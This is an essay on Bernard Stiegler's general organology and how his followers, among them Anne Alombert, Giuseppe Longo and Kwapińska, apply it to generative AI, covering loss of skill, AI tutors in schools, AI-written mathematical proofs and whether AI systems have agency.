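After Stiegler died in August 2020, several groups set out to continue his work. A tribute in the journal *Études digitales*, *Taking care of IT and generations* (2021), names the IRI team, a collective called Internation-Digital Studies and the successor to Ars Industrialis. Bishop explains in *Bernard Stiegler and the Internation Project* (2022) that the Internation group brought together scientists, philosophers, artists, business leaders and doctors to work on an economic response to climate change. Its members did not want it to be a "Stiegler project".

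IRI held its annual conference in December 2025 and won European funding in early 2026 for another Luanti project. It also develops the software for écri+, a ten-year project by French universities to test and improve students' written French. Noel Fitzpatrick of TU Dublin leads most of the work of the international Digital Studies network, and *Études digitales* continues under Franck Cormerais and Armen Khatchatourov. IRI next plans a "clinic" where people can discuss how AI has unsettled their work. The first workshops are scheduled for the second half of 2026.

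Gerald Moore, whom IRI's *Programme colloque ORGANOGENESE* (2015) lists as a philosopher in Durham University's modern languages department, had hoped for much more from digital studies. In 2017 he argued that it was another name for general organology and should be the basis for reinventing the humanities and the whole university. He defined its subject as how Stiegler's three kinds of organ shape one another: tools, the rules for adopting them, and human beings.

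Moore was right that digital studies and general organology overlap. Stiegler told his Leuven audience that the network studied every form of artificial memory, back to the earliest humans, so "digital" is an odd name for a field that includes flint tools. But the two are not identical, because IRI added the attempt to build instruments and try them out with people.

When asked what he would do first as minister of education, Stiegler said he would need to be minister of research too, because digital tools were changing how people produce knowledge as well as how they pass it on. He wanted to start with new doctoral schools. In Leuven he proposed bringing digital technology into master's degrees, then teacher training and finally primary schools. But he thought children should learn drawing, writing and photography first, and use computers only at 15 or 16. IRI's Luanti workshops take place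 in French middle schools, where most pupils are younger than that.

No university appears to have reorganized itself on these lines. The name has spread further than the programme. The University of Michigan, for example, has a Digital Studies Institute that did not grow out of Stiegler's work. His programme has a network, a journal, a conference and a group of local projects that depend heavily on grants. Moore's argument could still be right, since a physicist or historian could benefit from studying how instruments shape their subject. But sceptical colleagues would want to see a clear result, such as students who understood the *Republic* better because they had argued over its categories.

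## Applying the method to AI systems

Stiegler died more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He wrote a good deal about artificial intelligence, but he had in mind trading programs, recommendation engines and software that searches for patterns in large data sets. His followers have had to work out what general organology implies about programs that generate text.

Stiegler's main claim was that AI takes over theoretical knowledge and decisions, much as the loom took over the weaver's know-how. One of his examples in *Automatic Society* (2015) was Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, who told Congress in October 2008 that banks' risk models had failed because they relied mostly on data from two decades of good times. For Stiegler, this made Greenspan a proletarian too, because software had absorbed the theory and Greenspan could no longer tell when the system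 he oversaw was wrong.

Stiegler explained the problem using Immanuel Kant's distinction between the understanding, which sorts experience under rules, and reason, which judges what to make of the result. Computers can do the sorting faster than anyone, and he feared that people would treat the output as the decision. He called this "artificial stupidity", a phrase he used in the title of a 2018 lecture.

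The Greenspan case is better evidence for the worry about people than for the claim about calculation. Somebody should have asked whether two good decades were a fair guide to the next one. But a program can also use data from a longer period, so the case doesn't show that judgement is beyond calculation.

### Alombert on machines that write

Anne Alombert, who worked on the Plaine Commune programme, has done the most to extend Stiegler's view to generative AI. The title of her book *De la bêtise artificielle* ("On artificial stupidity", 2025) reflects her worry about what chatbots do to the people who use them, not a belief that chatbots are stupid. In an interview, she compared asking whether an algorithm is stupid or intelligent to asking whether a chair is sitting or standing (Alombert, Verdier and Lemoine, *Aux miroirs de l'Intelligence Artificielle*, 2026).

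In *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?*, Alombert starts from a myth in Plato's *Phaedrus*. The god Theuth offers writing to King Thamous of Egypt as a remedy for poor memory, and the king replies that people who rely on it will stop exercising their own memories. Alombert argues that people who use generative AI to write hand over expression as well as memory. To write a letter, people have to draw on their own experience and imagine the reader. Each person does this differently, whereas a language model calculates a probable sequence of words from what others have written. She expects writing to become more uniform, especially as companies train new models on text that older models produced.

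Alombert similarly worries that heavy chatbot users may lose the knowledge of how to get on with others, which would be proletarianization in Stiegler's sense. Other people disagree, get bored and misunderstand, and learning to deal with this changes a person, whereas a chatbot is always available and requires no patience from the user.

Alombert's evidence for loss of skill is weaker than her argument. She cites an MIT study in which 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or unaided. People who were used to ChatGPT showed weaker brain connectivity when they later wrote unaided, but only 18 participants returned for that session, when the conditions were swapped. Alombert grants that the study may not be representative.

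Most of her remedies concern institutions and software design. She would stop chatbots from saying "I", because the pronoun suggests a self and companies profit from the attachment that follows. European law already restricts deceptive interfaces, and she would extend the restriction to chatbots that say "I". She wants users to see sources by default and to be able to choose how a chatbot addresses them. She also wants companies to study side effects before a mass release, as drug makers do.

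She and the economist Gaël Giraud also suggested that AI companies pay into a democratically run fund for new cultural work and contributory platforms, since they train their models on what other people wrote. She supports "algorithmic pluralism", which would oblige social networks to let outsiders supply recommendation systems. For many tasks, she would prefer small specialized models that run locally.

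Alombert insists that whether a technology is a remedy or a poison depends partly on what engineers build, as well as on how people use it. She helped develop a tool that transcribes videos so that researchers can search for a word and jump to the moment when somebody says it. Like a chatbot, the tool uses AI, but it sends researchers back to the source. Alombert usefully corrects Stiegler, who tended to explain a technology's effects by its users' knowledge and circumstances.

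She also calls the industrial model behind today's generative AI "intrinsically toxic", but her argument doesn't support so strong a verdict. A commercial chatbot can do harm in one setting and good in another, as Stiegler would readily have agreed. The prior trials she proposes would help tell these settings apart, and schools would be a good place to start.

### An AI tutor in the classroom

Suppose two schools each buy an AI tutor for maths. In the first, teachers direct how pupils use it during lessons. In the second, pupils get a login and use it whenever they like. By the end of the year, marks have risen in the first school and fallen in the second.

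The imaginary schools can illustrate how someone might apply general organology. An organologist would start with the pupils' minds. A pupil who already knows some algebra can tell when an explanation has helped and ask a better question next. Similarly, Charlie Parker learned so much from the phonograph because he could already play. Weaker pupils may be more likely to accept an answer and move on.

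The software also matters, since a software tutor that gives hints leaves the pupil with work to do, while one that supplies finished solutions may not. The institution matters as well, because a teacher who leads the sessions can decide when pupils put the tutor away and can notice when a child has copied something without understanding it. Pupils who are only given a login have to do all of this themselves, perhaps late at night before a deadline. In Stiegler's terms, the first school's arrangement looks more like adoption and the second's more like adaptation.

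This account is plausible, but the marks alone couldn't confirm it, because the schools might also differ in their pupils, software or exams. An organologist could have explained the opposite result equally well, by saying that pupils left alone with the tutor had learned to work independently while the others had got used to waiting for the teacher.

A better test would give similar classes the same AI tutor and vary only whether the teacher leads its use. A few months later, researchers could test whether the students can still solve the problems and spot a mistake in a worked answer without the tutor. The results would lend some support to general organology if people using the method had correctly predicted which classes would do better.

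### Can calculation produce anything new?

Stiegler also argued that AI makes things more predictable, no matter who uses it. Vanvlasselaer (2025) reconstructs the argument in a master's thesis, *Un avenir commun au sein de la société numérique*. Because an algorithm follows formal rules, it leaves fewer possibilities open wherever it is applied. Stiegler called this an increase in entropy. He argued that only living beings can bring about a "bifurcation", a turn that nobody could have calculated from what came before.

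"Entropy" here loosely means a loss of variety. In information theory, by contrast, a more predictable message has less entropy. The argument can be made without the word, but it depends on the premise that calculation can't yield anything really new.

Vanvlasselaer thinks the premise may hold for classical algorithms but is probably wrong for neural networks. He reads Stiegler as tracing bifurcations to consciousness. The functionalist theory of mind holds that consciousness depends on how a system's parts connect rather than on what they are made of, so an artificial network might be conscious, and might then be capable of bifurcations too. He calls this a personal opinion, and one of his less solid ones. The argument is also needlessly indirect, because people can check whether a machine has produced something new without first deciding whether it is conscious.

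Mathematics offers a good check. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s. It concerns two ways of calculating a single number from a square table of numbers. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For large tables, the minus signs allow shortcuts that make the determinant fairly easy to compute. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using only addition and multiplication.

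The AI systems proved him right. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that Anthropic's proof requires the number of steps for an *n*-by-*n* table to grow at least as fast as 2 to the power of a constant times (log *n*)^(4/3). That eventually exceeds any polynomial, such as *n*² or *n*¹⁰⁰. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks each logical step. Aaronson says in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that this certifies them well beyond what a journal would normally demand.

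Five months earlier, Alombert had listed a new mathematical theorem among the singular departures that renew a culture, along with a new style of painting and a new way of playing football. She had also said that generative AI wasn't really innovative, since people could already write the novels and recipes that ChatGPT produces. But nobody could already prove VP ≠ VNP, so by her standard, calculation has produced something new.

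The mathematician Giuseppe Longo develops Stiegler's view further in *La créativité du vivant face à l'émergence des corrélations*, a chapter in a 2025 volume that Alombert co-edited. He distinguishes emergence from the production of novelty. A hurricane takes a shape that nobody predicted, but it isn't creative. In his view, people find meaning in a language model's output the same way they may see an elephant in a cloud. Human novelty, he says, comes from creatures with bodies and histories who take risks, such as the astronomers who chose to describe the planets from the Sun's position, or a jazz singer who tries a new variation in front of an audience.

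The cloud is a poor comparison for a proof, because seeing an elephant in it depends on the viewer, while Lean accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who is looking. Longo also wrote that every new proof requires new concepts and structures. Either AI systems have now invented some, or the VP ≠ VNP proofs merely recombined old ideas and he is wrong.

The second reading has some support. Anthropic's proof adapts a tool from the mathematician Volker Strassen, and both companies' proofs finish with diagonalization, a nineteenth-century technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list. An earlier AI result fits the first reading better. In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Aaronson quotes his wife Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years,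 as saying that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code".

Longo also claimed, more narrowly, that language models can't produce proofs by contradiction because the chains of connections are too long for them. The November results count heavily against this, since a proof that no shortcut exists usually supposes that one does and derives a contradiction. Length is also no longer much of an obstacle. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove a generalized form of the hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of Lean code.

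The mistake seems to be treating a language model as a machine for producing averages. A model assigns probabilities to possible next words, but the most probable continuation of an unusual text can be unusual too. Companies have also trained models by rewarding answers that pass a check, which favours what works over what is common. The best-known programme for attacking Valiant's problem relied on algebraic geometry, but Anthropic's proof uses almost none.

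Alombert and Longo wrote before these proofs appeared, but both made arguments that could still defend their views. Alombert, following Simondon, argues that a pocket calculator and a person can reach the same sum by different operations, so we can't infer the process from the result. This is true, and a proof of VP ≠ VNP doesn't show that the model that wrote it understands or cares about anything. But this argument can't defend Stiegler and Alombert's prediction that automated culture would stop renewing itself, because that prediction depends on what machines produce, not how they produce it.

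### Mathematicians after the proofs

The argument about loss of skill still holds despite this, and may even be stronger. Experts would have plenty to do if a machine could only repeat the average, but they have more reason to hand their work over to one that proves what they could not.

In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), written the day after OpenAI released 372 results, Aaronson said that people had so far understood almost none of the proofs. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper so badly written that she needed AI to read it, and asked a model to assemble one of the key claims from passages scattered through the text. So a theorem can be certain while hardly anyone knows why it is true. Stiegler would have recognized this as knowledge that exists outside people and that people have not yet internalized.

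People do sometimes take knowledge produced by a machine back into their own understanding. On the day of the VP ≠ VNP proofs, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster method for finding the minimum-weight set of links that connects all the points of a network. Aaronson quotes their statement that AI had generated the main ideas. The three then verified, simplified and clarified the argument. This is adoption in Stiegler's sense. It depended on skills they had acquired before AI could do the work, and it's less clear how their students will acquire those skills.

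Institutions play a large part in this. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) recalls announcing a theorem on the last slide of a talk, just as he was leaving mathematics, and never writing out the proof. He had hoped somebody younger would, but mathematicians get credit for proving things first, so his claim had removed the incentive. If AI systems are the first to prove most results, universities will need to reward people for explaining them, or fewer people will bother to understand them. Bessis opens with the mathematician William Thurston's remark that mathematics produces understanding rather than theorems by themselves.

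Alombert's advice for schools follows the same reasoning. She wants children to count on their fingers and write out multiplications before they use a calculator, and to learn to build an argument before they write prompts. She would also have teachers grade students on the singularity of their interpretations and on what they produce together, because she thinks nobody can automate either. That assumption is a risky basis for an exam after November 2026. Her better reason is that students learn by interpreting a text themselves, even if a machine could do it for them.

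### Does AI act?

Kwapińska thinks general organology underestimates machines, because it attributes influence to them but not agency.

She traces this to Stiegler's idea of autonomy. Nobody is completely independent, since everyone relies on language, tools and other people. A person becomes autonomous by taking up such a dependence with care and making something of their own from it, as a believer might with a ritual. For Stiegler this requires desire, and desire aims at things that nobody can calculate or compare, such as justice or a person one loves. AI works by calculation, so on his view it can only simulate desire. It also can't take part in real dialogue, where both sides change each other, because it passes knowledge on without being changed by it.

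From this Kwapińska draws three limitations of general organology as a theory of AI:

1. Only human beings can have agency.
2. AI merely "subsists", or carries on, while people exist in a fuller sense.
3. What matter can do counts only for its part in human evolution.

Her alternative comes from the German philosopher Friedrich Schelling (1775–1854). Schelling regarded nature as a single productive whole, and on her reading an organ is anything that helps to form it. Even a crystal shows a kind of drive to take shape. On this view, agency is a matter of degree, and an AI system has some because it alters the organization of whatever it belongs to. She still considers Stiegler's the best contemporary account of how technology can erode societies, and recommends using Schelling alongside it for technologies that develop partly on their own.

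A defender of Stiegler can answer that this attributes agency too widely. If even a crystal has some agency, a regulator learns very little from being told that AI has some. Kwapińska argues that policymakers already seek to regulate AI itself as well as the people behind it, and cites the European Union's proposed AI Act. But the act puts its duties on the companies that supply and use AI systems, and there are good reasons to keep them there, since a language model can't be fined.

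Still, her objection has held up better than her remedy. Khanna and his colleagues said that the AI had worked out their main ideas with "minimal human intellectual intervention". That is a much more practical kind of agency than a crystal's, and "mere tool" is a poor description of such a system. The point about dialogue is also weaker than it was, because a company can use a conversation to train its next model, even though the chatbot's underlying model normally stays the same during the conversation. The exchange may therefore eventually change both sides, in ways the company decides.

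Stiegler's method could accommodate AI systems that can plan with one amendment. Under his definition, a change in technical organs already changes minds and institutions. A defender could drop the further claim that only the social level organizes anything, and allow that some technical organs pursue tasks and find their own means. The people who build and deploy them would remain responsible. The method would be less tidy, because the category of technical organs would include both hammers and systems that can plan.

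The media theorist Mark Hansen raises a different difficulty in *Feed-Forward* (2015), arguing that a theory built around human memory and attention will miss much of what devices with sensors do. Stiegler modelled artificial memory on the phonograph record and the film, which store something a person can consciously experience, but many sensors record things that nobody experiences. For example, a watch can register tiny changes in its wearer's heartbeat, and software can act on them before she feels anything.

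He is right about the model, and the concept of tertiary retention has to be extended to cover data that was never anybody's memory. The rest of the method is easier to apply. How the heartbeat data affects the wearer depends on whether it goes to her doctor, her employer or her insurer, and on whether she understands it well enough to object. Stiegler also worried about systems that act faster than people can deliberate, so he had at least seen the problem, although the phonograph was the wrong example to start from.
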